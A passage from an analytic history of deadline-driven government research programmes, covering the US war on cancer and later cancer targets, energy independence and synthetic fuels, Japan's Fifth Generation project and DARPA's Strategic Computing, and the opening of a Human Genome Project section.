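Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist, had lobbied Congress for medical research money since the 1940s. By the late 1960s that money was growing more slowly, and she had lost her most powerful allies in Congress. Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, a history of the campaign that followed, traces the campaign partly to a 1968 book by the doctor Solomon Garb. Garb wanted a cure for cancer to be a national goal, as putting a man into orbit had been. He thought the space programme had shown that money could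 buy scientific talent, and that an agency did better when it reported directly to the president.

In December 1969 a committee that Lasker had helped to form bought a full page in the *New York Times*, headed "Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer". The advertisement suggested doing so by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of drug treatment for childhood leukaemia, as saying that a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, the money and the planning that had gone into the Moon landing.

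Congress adopted the date in 1970, when both houses unanimously passed a resolution calling the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Its sponsor, Representative John Rooney, was normally one of the most feared budget-cutters in Congress. Rettig notes that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society called the goal preposterous, and that scientists kept quiet too. The date marked the country's bicentennial, whereas Kennedy had based his on engineers' studies. The resolution also didn't define what would count as conquering cancer, which is about a hundred different diseases.

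Scientists objected once legislation was on the way. Sol Spiegelman, who directed cancer research at Columbia University, said an all-out effort to find a cure would be like trying to reach the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity" (quoted in the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*).

### What the 1971 Act promised

In December 1970, a Senate panel whose members Lasker had helped to choose called for an independent cancer agency, a national plan, and a budget rising from $230 million to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. It gave no date for a cure, only "the earliest possible time". According to The Cancer Letter's *The False Allure of The Cancer Cure*, the 1976 goal was already fading from public appeals by 1971.

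President Nixon took up the cause of cancer research in January 1971 and called for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon". He was more cautious about how long it would take. In May, in his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, he warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". When he signed the law on 23 December, he said that nobody could confidently predict the rate of progress in medical research, according to the Cancer History Project's *Speeches, footage, and dispatches from Dec. 23, 1971*.

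*The National Cancer Act of 1971* aimed "to advance the national effort against cancer", but it didn't promise a cure or set a date for one. The rest of the law dealt with organisation and money. The National Cancer Institute stayed inside the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, but its director could now send a budget straight to the president. A three-member President's Cancer Panel had to meet at least twelve times a year, publish transcripts and report any delays to the White House. A larger advisory board had to report on progress every year, and the director had to submit an annual report and a five-year plan. On paper this was more regular scrutiny than Apollo had faced, but nobody had a test for when the work was complete.

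The public remembered the promise to conquer cancer within years rather than the terms of the statute. The Library of Medicine concludes that such talk raised hopes researchers could not meet and cost Lasker much of her influence.

### How the institute used the money

The cancer institute's annual appropriation rose from $233 million in 1971 to $762 million in 1976, only a little below the lower end of what the panel had asked for. By 1977 it had risen to three and a half times its 1971 level, while consumer prices had risen by about half. The Library of Medicine's statement that the Act's funding barely kept up with inflation during the 1970s therefore does not fit the early years. The Act set a ceiling of $1.59 billion over three years, a figure often quoted in accounts of it, and Congress provided about $1.4 billion. The programme was still small beside Apollo, as the institute's 1977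 budget was about a seventh of what NASA had spent in 1966, even before adjusting for inflation. But it got most of the money its backers had requested, so a broken funding promise does not explain why no cure was found.

The institute tried to manage some of its research as NASA had managed engineering, by writing a plan and issuing contracts for the parts. About 250 scientists in forty panels produced seven volumes of objectives and projects. Rettig found that the plan helped explain the programme to Congress but hardly affected its daily management, much like the planning charts at Polaris.

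The strongest of the contract programmes searched for viruses that cause human cancer, with the aim of making vaccines. In 1974 a review committee under the biologist Norman Zinder agreed that the viruses were worth studying but rejected the aim, because scientists knew too little about how cancer arises to assume that vaccines would work as they had against polio. The committee also found that programme officials dominated the review of contracts, and that some reviewers held contracts or hoped to get them. It was sure that open competition among more laboratories would have achieved much more with the same money. The institute then tightened its reviews.

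In 1976, the year of the promised cure, a team including Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus reported that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had originally come from normal cells. This helped to show that cancer can start with damage to a cell's own genes. Spiegelman had thought that basic discoveries of this kind must come first.

With no cure to report, the institute's leaders had to choose other signs of progress. In January 1975 its director, Frank Rauscher, published an upbeat account that relied heavily on how early doctors were finding tumours and how many patients survived for five years. The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021) reprinted it with comments by the epidemiologist Otis Brawley, who says that people still misuse survival figures to claim progress. Suppose a woman dies of breast cancer at 60. If doctors find the tumour when she is 57, she counts as a death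 within five years. If screening finds it at 54, she counts as a five-year survivor, though she lived no longer. The death rate across the whole population avoids this problem because it is not measured from the date of diagnosis.

Rauscher also praised a national breast-screening project that the institute had started in 1972 with the American Cancer Society. Brawley calls the project an example of putting science into practice too fast. Two years after Rauscher's article, a pathologist reviewed 506 very small growths that the project had found and decided that 66 were not cancer. Almost all of the women with those 66 growths had already been treated, usually by removal of the breast and the muscle beneath it.

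### Four more deadlines

American officials later announced four more cancer goals with dates. The table lists each one with the age-adjusted death rate, which is deaths per 100,000 people, corrected for the ageing of the population. The rates up to 2016 come mainly from the CDC's *Health, United States, 2016*, the federal table *Death Rates from Malignant Neoplasms, by Selected Characteristics*, and the National Cancer Institute's *Age-adjusted U.S. Death Rates by Year, Race and Sex*.

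| Goal | Set in | Due | Death rate when set | Death rate when due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer | 1970 | 1976 | 198.6 | 207.9 (in 1980) |
| Halve the rate projected for 2000 | 1984–85 | 2000 | about 211 | 199.6 |
| End suffering and death from cancer | 2003 | 2015 | 190.1 | 158.7 |
| Make ten years' progress in five | 2016 | 2021 | 155.9 | about 147 |
| Halve the rate in 25 years | 2022 | 2047 | about 142 | about 71 needed |

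#### Halving deaths by 2000

The goal for 2000 was the best worked out of the four. The institute committed to it in 1984, and its advisory board approved a detailed report in July 1985. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*, the institute aimed to bring the death rate in 2000 to half of what it would have been on then-current trends, which it expected to push the rate up. Later accounts often describe the goal as cutting the death rate in half, which would have been a larger reduction.

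It also set intermediate targets. Adult smoking was to fall from about 34% to 15%, the share of women aged 40 to 70 having a yearly mammogram was to rise from 15% to 80%, and survival after treatment was to improve by 1.5% every year. ACCC's *The next fifteen years*, written for community cancer centres in 1986, projected that treatment would supply 20 to 25 percentage points of the 50% cut. The institute said it would need about $2 billion a year by 1990, and Congress gave it about $1.6 billion.

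These targets made the plan easy to check, and it was soon clearly failing. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *'War on Cancer' Strategy Challenged by Critics* reported that the death rate was still rising by about 0.5% a year, mostly because of lung cancer. Vincent DeVita, who had been director when the institute set the goal, objected to the single-minded focus on "body counts". The Cancer Letter's *Progress Toward Year 2000 Goal Slow* reported that in January 1990 the advisory board said it was too early to judge, since the latest data were for 1987.

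Two years later Alfred Haynes, who chaired the institute's advisers on prevention, called the objectives motivating and useful but "wishful thinking", as The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Begins Reassessment Of Year 2000 Goals* reports. A quarter of adults still smoked. The advisers complained that the government discouraged smoking while subsidising tobacco farming, and the administration was proposing to cut the institute's prevention budget by $15 million. Adult smoking did not fall below 15% until about 2017.

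If the death rate had kept rising as it did between 1970 and 1990, it would have reached about 225 in 2000. The actual rate was about 11% lower, so the reduction was roughly a fifth of what the institute had planned.

#### The 2015 target and the first Cancer Moonshot

In 2003 the institute's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced that it would eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He meant that people would still get cancer but would live with it rather than die of it. The death rate fell by 17% over that period, but the number of Americans dying of cancer each year rose from about 557,000 to about 596,000 because the population was growing and ageing.

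President Barack Obama launched the first Cancer Moonshot in January 2016 and put Vice President Joe Biden in charge. *Cancer moonshot misses the mark*, a critical article by Bailey, quotes the task force's goal as "a decade's worth of progress" in five years. Nobody defined a decade's worth, so any claim of success or failure is hard to check. Judged by the death rate, the programme missed its goal, because the rate fell by about 6% in the next five years, after falling by about 8% in the previous five. That is a weak test, because new research takes years to reach patients and the pandemic disrupted care in 2020.

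Some scientists disliked the name as well as the vagueness. Craig Thompson, then head of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, objected in its *Mission Possible?*, much as Spiegelman had, that researchers still did not understand all the basic science.

#### Halving the rate by 2047

In February 2022 Biden, by then president, relaunched the Moonshot to cut the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. The goal has a clear test of completion, but its deadline falls long after the end of his presidency. The White House office that coordinated the effort closed when his administration ended in January 2025.

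To halve the US cancer death rate in 25 years, it must fall by about 2.7% a year. Between 2018 and 2022 it fell by about 1.5% a year, which would cut it by 31% over 25 years. From 1990 to 2015 it fell by 27%. Banik, Ruan and colleagues modelled a similar goal for Canada in *Shooting for the Moon* and found that existing measures could prevent about 30% of cancer deaths by 2050. All three figures suggest that the US will get a little over halfway to its goal without new treatments or a much faster spread of old ones.

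The National Cancer Institute publishes a separate federal target of 122.7 deaths per 100,000 by 2030. The rate would have to fall to about 114 by then to be on course for Biden's goal, so the government could meet its 2030 target and still be behind.

More modest targets of this kind have a better record. The federal goal for 2020, which *Surveillance for Cancer Incidence and Mortality* gives as 161.4, was about 10% below the 2007 rate, and the country reached it in 2014. The target roughly matched what the existing trend would deliver, so it was easy to reach, and reaching it is weak evidence that any programme worked.

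### Why the death rate fell

The American cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by about a third by 2022. In *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts*, Goddard and colleagues (2024) used computer models to estimate that the country avoided 5.9 million deaths from five cancers between 1975 and 2020. About 58% of these were lung cancer deaths avoided because people smoked less. Screening, which includes removing growths before they become cancer, accounted for about 22%, and treatment for about 20%.

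The five cancers were breast, cervical, bowel, lung and prostate. The study left out childhood leukaemia, testicular cancer and Hodgkin's disease, where drugs have made the most dramatic difference, so it probably understates treatment's share for cancer as a whole. Screening and treatment are also hard to separate, because finding a tumour early helps only if doctors can then treat it. Still, smoking's lead is so large that these problems are unlikely to change the order. The study starts before the 1991 peak, but falling lung cancer deaths also accounted for much of the decline after it.

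*Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar, 1997), written when the cancer death rate had only just begun to fall, was harsher. It found that the rate had dropped by 1% between 1991 and 1994, credited most of this to fewer cases and earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments largely disappointing. Later drugs have made that judgement of treatment too gloomy, but the paper was right that fewer cases and earlier detection mattered more.

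The people who wanted an Apollo-style programme for cancer were mostly looking for a cure in the laboratory, but the largest gain came from persuading people to stop smoking. The Senate panel already knew in 1970 that smoking was driving up lung cancer. Much of the drop in smoking came from health warnings, taxes and smoking bans, and the cancer institute was only one of the bodies behind them. It is therefore hard to credit the 1971 Act with most of the fall in cancer deaths, though the research it paid for contributed to better screening and drugs.

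### Energy independence by 1980

In October 1973 Arab oil exporters stopped selling to the United States because of its support for Israel in that month's war. On 7 November Nixon announced Project Independence, which aimed to make the country able to meet its own energy needs by 1980, "in the spirit of Apollo, with the determination of the Manhattan Project". The government published its detailed study of how to do this a year after he set the deadline.

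In January 1975, President Gerald Ford replaced the goal of self-sufficiency by 1980 with a much looser one: ending the country's vulnerability to foreign suppliers by 1985. The figures below, from the federal Energy Information Administration, show net imports of oil and oil products.

| Year | Net imports (million barrels a day) | Share of US consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 6.0 | 35% |
| 1977 | 8.6 | 46% |
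| 1980 | 6.4 | 37% |
| 1985 | 4.3 | 27% |
| 2005 | 12.5 | 60% |
| 2020 | −0.6 | net exporter |

In 1980 the United States depended on foreign oil slightly more than it had when Nixon spoke. Price controls had worked against the goal by keeping American oil cheap, which encouraged people to use it and discouraged companies from drilling for more.

The country did meet one later target. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter aimed to hold oil imports to 6 million barrels a day by 1985, and imports that year were well below that, mainly because the price of oil more than doubled after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Drivers bought smaller cars and power stations switched to other fuels, while new oil arrived from Alaska. When oil became cheap again, imports climbed for twenty years. The country became a net exporter in 2020, forty years late, after private companies had learned to extract oil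 and gas from shale by fracturing the rock. Federal research on gas shales in the late 1970s helped them, though officials had set no deadline for this.

### The synthetic fuels targets

In June 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to pay for plants that would make oil and gas substitutes from coal, shale and tar sands. The targets were the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The corporation could start with up to $20 billion, and Congress envisaged as much as $88 billion in all. The chemistry was already proven, since Germany had made much of its wartime aviation fuel from coal.

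The corporation mostly offered guarantees. It could promise to make up the difference if the market price fell below an agreed level, or to repay a company's loans if the company could not. This made sense only if oil stayed expensive, as most forecasters expected, but the price fell from over $30 a barrel in 1981 to under $15 in 1986. Exxon abandoned a huge shale project in Colorado in May 1982. In 1985 Congress voted to abolish the corporation, and it closed the next year, before the deadline for its first target.

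The largest plant of the period that operated was Great Plains in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas. The Department of Energy, rather than the corporation, guaranteed its loans. Its owners defaulted in 1985, but the plant worked and kept running for decades under new owners. It produced the equivalent of about 23,000 barrels of oil a day, less than a twentieth of the 1987 target.

Defenders can fairly call such schemes insurance against high oil prices, and if oil had risen to $80, people might now cite the corporation as a triumph. But a production target is an expensive way to buy insurance. The target of 2 million barrels a day committed the government to building an industry before anyone knew whether it could compete. A few demonstration plants would have shown whether the technology worked and what it cost. Later federal programmes for solar power set targets for cost instead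 of production.

### Does the comparison with Apollo explain the failure?

A 2009 Congressional Research Service report compared federal energy research with Apollo and the Manhattan Project on funding, the threat, the clarity of the goal and the customer for the technology.

Funding for energy research averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980, the same as Apollo's average. But its peak was much smaller than Apollo's as a share of national income, and the funding fell quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018), the main energy programmes peaked at $8.6 billion in 1979, in 2016 dollars, and had dropped to about $2 billion a year by the late 1990s.

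The threat behind the energy programmes was mainly economic, whereas the Manhattan Project and Apollo responded to a military enemy or rival. Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", but the sense of danger rose and fell with the price of petrol. Apollo had one clear goal, while energy officials wanted diverse sources, commercial success and a clean environment, which often conflicted. The government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, but energy technology has to be sold to private buyers, who can choose something cheaper.

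These differences are real, but they don't show which one mattered, because the two successes did better on every criterion except average annual spending. The cancer and synthetic fuels programmes help to separate them. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had a working technology and a goal as clear as Kennedy's, with a number and a date. It failed because private buyers could get cheaper oil elsewhere, so the customer criterion explains its failure well, while the clarity of its goal does not.

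The same four criteria poorly explain why the campaign to cure cancer by 1976 failed. It had a frightening enemy, a simple goal, rapidly growing funds and customers who would have paid almost anything, but it lacked the science, which is not among the criteria. The omission is understandable because the Service was comparing programmes to advise Congress on energy, where working technologies already existed. Anyone who uses the criteria to judge a new moonshot should also ask how much of the necessary knowledge already exists.

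### The Moon and the ghetto

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson took up a common complaint of the time, that a country able to land a man on the Moon should be able to solve the problems of its poor city neighbourhoods. James Webb, the former head of NASA, had argued in 1969 that the agency's management style could help with problems on Earth. Nelson thought that comparing the two tasks misunderstood both, and he made knowledge central to the question.

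Apollo's engineers largely knew how to get to the Moon, and one organisation could do the job without millions of people changing how they lived. We know far less about how to teach every poor child to read. People also disagree about what a good solution would be, and many teachers, parents, landlords and officials would have to act differently, though some of them would be worse off. Nelson criticised three kinds of expert for seeing only part of the problem. Some treated policy as a calculation of costs and benefits, others blamed badly designed organisations, and others wanted more research.

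He also examined two technical projects that looked more like Apollo: the supersonic airliner and the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. He criticised the government for committing early to particular designs when nobody knew whether airlines or power companies would want them. The synthetic fuels programme ran into the same customer problem a few years after the book came out.

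Nelson and the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz later turned the argument into a practical test in *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008). They thought research was a good bet when a technology directly caused the intended effect, when people could measure that effect without much argument, and when researchers were improving a technical core that already worked. Vaccines do well on all three rules, while methods of teaching reading do badly.

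Mariana Mazzucato, a prominent advocate of mission-oriented policy, is more hopeful in *Mission Economy* (2021). She accepts that social problems are harder than landing on the Moon because they involve politics, regulation and behaviour as well as technology. She argues that governments can still set missions for them if they involve citizens in choosing the goals. This could plausibly help people agree on goals, but it cannot supply missing scientific knowledge.

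Apollo fits poorly with the claim that a moonshot needs agreed goals, because most Americans in 1961 did not want to pay for it. Kennedy needed the agreement of Congress, and then of one agency and its contractors. Public agreement matters more when millions of people have to change what they do for the programme to work.

Nelson thought Apollo had both political agreement and the necessary technical knowledge, and cancer and energy each lacked one of these. Congress agreed unanimously on conquering cancer, but scientists did not know how to do it. In energy, engineers could already make fuel from coal, but Americans did not agree that energy independence was worth paying more for. Smoking fits his argument best, because doctors had known for years before the 1971 Act that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and the slow part was getting smokers, tobacco farmers and Congress to act on it.

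## 1981–1993: Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1981 Japan held a conference in Tokyo to tell foreign researchers about its plan to build a new kind of computer within about ten years, one that could reason and understand speech and pictures. Two years later the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, published a ten-year plan that included driverless army vehicles and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. These were the first large state programmes to promise intelligent machines by a set date. The synthetic fuels programme had started from proven chemistry, but in 1981 nobody knew how to make a computer understand camera images.

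### What Japan promised

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had some reason for confidence, because it had organised a joint chip-making project in the 1970s and Japanese companies went on to dominate the memory chip market. *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), which is critical of the Fifth Generation project, reports that MITI hoped to repeat this success in computers, where IBM led, and to answer the complaint that Japan only copied American technology. Engineers had counted four generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors, so MITI called its machine the fifth.

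The original aims included:

- a parallel computer, meaning one with many processors working at once, that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second;
- a typewriter that took dictation, and systems that answered spoken questions;
- systems that stored and interpreted pictures;
- translation between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, leaving people to correct the rest.

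Logic machines in 1983 performed about 10,000 inferences a second, according to Roland and Shiman (2002) in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the American programme. The speed target therefore required machines at least 10,000 times faster.

### Logic programming

In most programming languages, the programmer writes a list of steps. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer searches them for the answer to a question. The best-known language of this kind is Prolog, in which a small program about a family looks like this:

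```
parent(ann, dan).
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, carol).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The last line means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To check whether Ann is Carol's grandparent, Prolog looks for a child of Ann and finds Dan. No fact lists Dan as a parent of Carol, so Prolog backtracks, which means it goes back to try another possibility, and succeeds with Bob. Each match of a question to a fact or rule is roughly one inference. The approach looked ideal for parallel computers because one processor could check Dan while another checked Bob.

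This was hard to do on a large scale. Keeping every untried possibility available across hundreds of processors takes a lot of computing resources, and a printed line or sent message cannot be undone. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) recounts that the project changed languages when it tried to combine logic programming with parallel machines. The new languages used committed choice, in which each rule has a condition called a guard, and the computer follows the first rule whose guard succeeds and abandons the others. If it commits to Dan, it never tries Bob and misses the right answer. To avoid this, the programmer has to write out the search for alternatives, which Prolog was supposed to handle.

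*Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* argues that the Fifth Generation project could not have avoided losing logical completeness, because a program that interacts with the world has to commit to its choices and so gives up the guarantee of finding every answer. The argument is good evidence that pure logic could not be the foundation for all computing that the project's enthusiasts had hoped for. It does not explain why the machines failed commercially. The project's engineers wrote a working operating system in a committed-choice language, and few customers would have rejected a fast computer for being logically incomplete.

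### Three stages and ¥54 billion

In 1982 MITI and several companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

| Stage | Main work | Machines |
|---|---|---|
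| 1982–84 | Basic technology, developed on existing computers | A logic computer for one user, at roughly 30,000 inferences a second |
| 1985–88 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | 64 linked processors, at several million a second |
| 1989–92 | Prototypes and evaluation | Up to 512 linked processors, at over 100 million a second |

The final machines reached the lower end of the speed target. *The Japanese Threat*, a history of the project on the teaching site KubeDojo, notes that ICOT extended the last stage to four years, so the work finished about a year late.

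The other aims had narrowed by then. *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project, outline of plan and results* (Kurozumi, 1991) summarised the objectives as new technologies, "especially parallel processing and inference technologies", for handling knowledge. ICOT had largely given up on speech and pictures, and from 1986 other Japanese institutes worked on speech translation and a large electronic dictionary. ICOT used its machines to compare proteins, lay out chips and reason about legal cases, and a theorem prover running on them settled several open questions in algebra. This was respectable research, but visitors to the 1981 conference would have expected a machine that could hold a conversation.

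### Why ordinary computers overtook the special ones

ICOT designed its processors specifically for logic programs. By the early 1990s, an ordinary workstation with good software could run such programs about as fast as one of ICOT's processors, and it could run other kinds of programs too.

American planners made the same mistake. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) forecast that improving circuits would make conventional single-processor computers at most 20 to 30% faster each year, or 6 to 14 times faster after a decade, so special and parallel machines looked like the only way forward. From the mid-1980s, microprocessors improved by about 50% a year, or more than fifty times in a decade. Their makers could spread the cost of each new design over huge sales and replace it every few years, while ICOT built a handful of machines on a ten-year plan. DARPA also intended to buy 25 to 40 computers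 a year designed for Lisp, the main language of American AI research. According to Roland and Shiman, more powerful general workstations destroyed the market for these machines.

*Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) attributes the failure of MITI's strategy to Japanese companies' refusal to turn ICOT's hardware into products. The refusal was probably more a symptom than a cause, since the hardware ran little existing software and was losing its speed advantage. MITI effectively accepted this after the main project ended in March 1993, when it funded two more years of work in which ICOT moved its software to ordinary computers.

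### Was the return in people and ideas?

ICOT ended with a public conference, gave its software away and collected evaluations from foreign experts. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) thought the project had shown that logic could be a single, efficient framework for designing machines and software together, and that parallelism brought enormous gains. He also described his contacts with the researchers so that readers could allow for them. Another evaluator, the computer scientist Evan Tick, wrote in his *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that he had spent a year at ICOT on an American grant. Such evaluators understood the work better than any outsider could, but they already believed in logic programming, so their reports are good evidence of what ICOT built and weaker evidence that it was worth building.

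*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* defends the project for its results on parallel machines, databases and theorem proving, and for training a generation of Japanese researchers in fields the country had neglected. Both benefits are real, but $417 million for about 100 engineers is more than $4 million each. That figure overstates the cost of the training, because the money also paid for the machines, and company staff outside ICOT learned from the work too. Even so, a government that mainly wanted more computer scientists could have trained far more of them at universities with the same money. The claim about parallel computing has held up better, since nearly all fast computers are now parallel, but their designs owe little to ICOT's logic processors.

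### The rivalry

The Fifth Generation project did more to prompt spending by other governments than to produce intelligent machines. In September 1982 Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. Japan had overtaken American companies in memory chips within a decade, and Kahn called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on its response over ten years, more than twice the Fifth Generation's total budget. Nineteen American companies also formed a research consortium, which opened in 1983 and spent $300 million over eight years.

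Britain sent a delegation to the Tokyo conference and considered joining the Japanese project, but set up the Alvey Programme instead. Alvey ran from 1984 to 1990 with about £350 million from government and industry. It supported joint research by companies and universities on chips, software and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. It did not have to deliver a showcase machine by a set date. Alvey got rivals to work together but did not rescue the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind the Fifth Generation, bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

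### How DARPA chose its dates

Roland and Shiman's history is the main source on the American programme. DARPA commissioned it and later withdrew its funding, so the authors were not writing to please the agency, though they never got full access to its records.

They describe a long argument between Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. Kahn wanted to fund research in chips, parallel computers and AI, and expected useful products to follow. He compared demanding exact results to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they would find before they set out. Cooper thought Congress would pay only for specific military products with dates attached. Kahn thought this was how NASA worked, and that it suited engineering better than research.

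In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer who had just joined the agency, rewrite the plan. Kahn agreed to supply the timetable on condition that nobody's name appeared on the document. He asked experts to forecast where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money. Most worked in laboratories that DARPA already funded, so many of the dates came from people who stood to receive the money. When researchers told programme manager Clinton Kelly what was reasonable for computer vision, he "sort of added twenty percent", but had to give up part of the increase when they objected.

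The plan's central idea was that military applications would drive the research. A vehicle's speed, for example, determined how quickly it had to interpret each picture, which determined how fast its computers had to be and therefore what chips they needed. The plan included detailed timelines to 1993, but warned against treating them as a closed PERT chart of the kind Polaris was known for.

### The three showcases

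DARPA gave each armed service an application, partly to win its support for the programme. The army's was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which the DARPA plan described as a reconnaissance vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, avoid obstacles and report what it saw. The plan estimated that the vision system alone would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. A later section put the figure at a trillion. The computing hardware had to fit into at most 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt. The first general-purpose computer to reach a trillion calculations a second did so in December 1996 and filled a large room.

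In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won a 42-month, $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. DARPA soon added a public demonstration for May 1985. Roland and Shiman think it may have timed this for budget hearings in Congress. To be ready, the company bought most of the parts off the shelf. The vehicle drove 1,016 metres along a paved road in 1,060 seconds, about walking pace. It used its cameras for 870 metres, though the rules allowed it to drive without them for a quarter of the way. DARPA said it had gone a hundred times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. That November it passed a harder test, with a sharp bend and a turn at a junction, at up to 10 kilometres an hour. It never came close to crossing open country at 60 kilometres an hour, and DARPA had closed the programme by the end of the decade.

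The air force's Pilot's Associate was planned as five cooperating expert systems that would monitor the aircraft's condition, judge threats, and help the pilot plan and choose tactics. The DARPA plan proposed a proper test, comparing pilots' combat performance with and without the system on instrumented ranges. In March 1988 a team led by Lockheed gave a demonstration that impressed the air force's scientists. DARPA, which a presidential commission had urged to build more prototypes for use in the field, then ordered the programme to stop exploratory work and produce a system that would run on existing computers in an existing aircraft. The final system, shown in June 1992, was officially an "unqualified success", but Captain Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, considered it a failure and thought its displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system was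 in operational use by 2000.

The navy's battle management programme was the least dramatic and probably the best organised. One part went aboard an aircraft carrier, and the other served the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor. Developers at Pearl Harbor worked in a room near the operations centre and received the same live data as the centre. Naval officers tried each prototype and told the developers what to change.

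### What happened to the research targets

The targets below come from the 1983 plan, and the outcomes from Roland and Shiman.

| Field | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1992 | Dropped by 1987 |
| Speech | Sentences from any speaker, 10,000-word vocabulary, by 1992 | Met |
| Written language | A system that understands streams of text and helps several people plan, by 1993 | Ahead of the plan's targets for vocabulary and error rates |
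| Expert systems | 30,000 rules, running at up to five times real time, by about 1993 | No general-purpose system; only custom-built ones |

The results varied mainly with how much researchers already understood. DARPA had stopped funding speech recognition in 1976 for lack of progress, but by 1979 researchers had found that speech signals were much easier to analyse than they had thought. They could then estimate statistically which words a sound represented, and the method improved with more data and faster computers. DARPA also had competing teams run their programs on the same recordings, which made progress easy to measure. In computer vision, more computing power helped much less, because nobody had a method for interpreting an image as well as a person can.

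DARPA wanted a general-purpose program for building expert systems, which any user could fill with specialist rules. It backed two small companies, one of which had not yet released a product. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, an AI sceptic, took over DARPA's computing office and refused to extend their funding. He thought expert systems worked because of clever programming for narrow problems, so there might be no general principles to build into a general tool. Frederick Hayes-Roth, a research leader at one of the companies, came to a similar view, and wrote in 1993 that the existing technology had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

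### How the programme disappeared

By some estimates 85% of DARPA's projects fail, and the agency usually just moves on. That was harder with Strategic Computing, which it had announced to Congress with a ten-year timetable. DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on the programme after 1988, and it never released a revised plan that demoted machine intelligence to a branch of software. In March 1990 its new director, Craig Fields, did not name the programme in his budget testimony. The parallel computing work moved into a much larger federal programme for scientific calculation, and by 1993 Strategic Computing was no longer in the budget. DARPA had changed its goal from machine intelligence to fast calculation without announcing that it had missed the original goal.

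The best defence of the American programme is its work on parallel computing, which went straight into its successor. The benefit to industry is less clear, because the maker of the Connection Machine, a DARPA-supported computer with up to 65,536 simple processors, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. It is fairer to credit the American programme with training specialists than the Japanese one, because the 1983 plan identified a shortage of them and set out to reduce it. Supporters also say that DART, a program that helped the military schedule transport from 1991, repaid thirty years of DARPA's spending on AI. That is difficult to check, because nobody knows what planners would have used otherwise.

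In the review *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen wonders what might have happened if Strategic Computing had supported networks instead of AI, since Tim Berners-Lee invented the web with almost no funding. The comparison is a little unfair, as the web runs on the internet, which DARPA had paid for. But DARPA's network research, the agency's most influential work in computing, had no public deadline because its manager had kept it out of Strategic Computing to avoid the politics and publicity.

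### What the deadlines did

In Japan the ten-year deadline gave ICOT stable funding and a speed target its engineers could work towards. It also tied them to a kind of processor they had chosen before they knew how fast ordinary processors would improve. They came close to meeting the deadline, but by then the target no longer mattered much. A target set relative to the best ordinary computer of the day would have exposed the problem years earlier.

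In the United States, the deadlines helped win money from Congress but then made the plan harder to carry out. The applications were supposed to use the new research, but Martin Marietta started work before DARPA had signed any contracts for the vehicle's vision research. Most of those contracts came in 1985 and some in 1986. With a demonstration due every few months, the company had little time to try experimental software.

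Ronald Ohlander, who managed the vision research, had expected this. He paid Carnegie Mellon University to run a smaller vehicle on which researchers could test ideas without having to prepare for a public demonstration. He also wanted to see what a university could do with much less money. Carnegie Mellon kept building such vehicles after DARPA gave up on Martin Marietta's. In 1995 one of them steered itself for 98% of a drive across the United States, while a person worked the accelerator and brakes. Motorways are much easier than open country, so this was far from the 1983 promise. DARPA returned to the problem in 2004 with a cash-prize race for driverless vehicles.

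## 1988–2003: the Human Genome Project

DARPA's plan for machine vision depended on discoveries that nobody could schedule, whereas biologists in the late 1980s already knew how to read DNA. But reading all of a person's DNA would have cost several times more than anyone was willing to pay. The Human Genome Project, an international effort led by the United States, aimed to do it by 2005. Its scientists declared the work complete in April 2003, although they had left out about 8% of the genome.

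### Reading three billion letters

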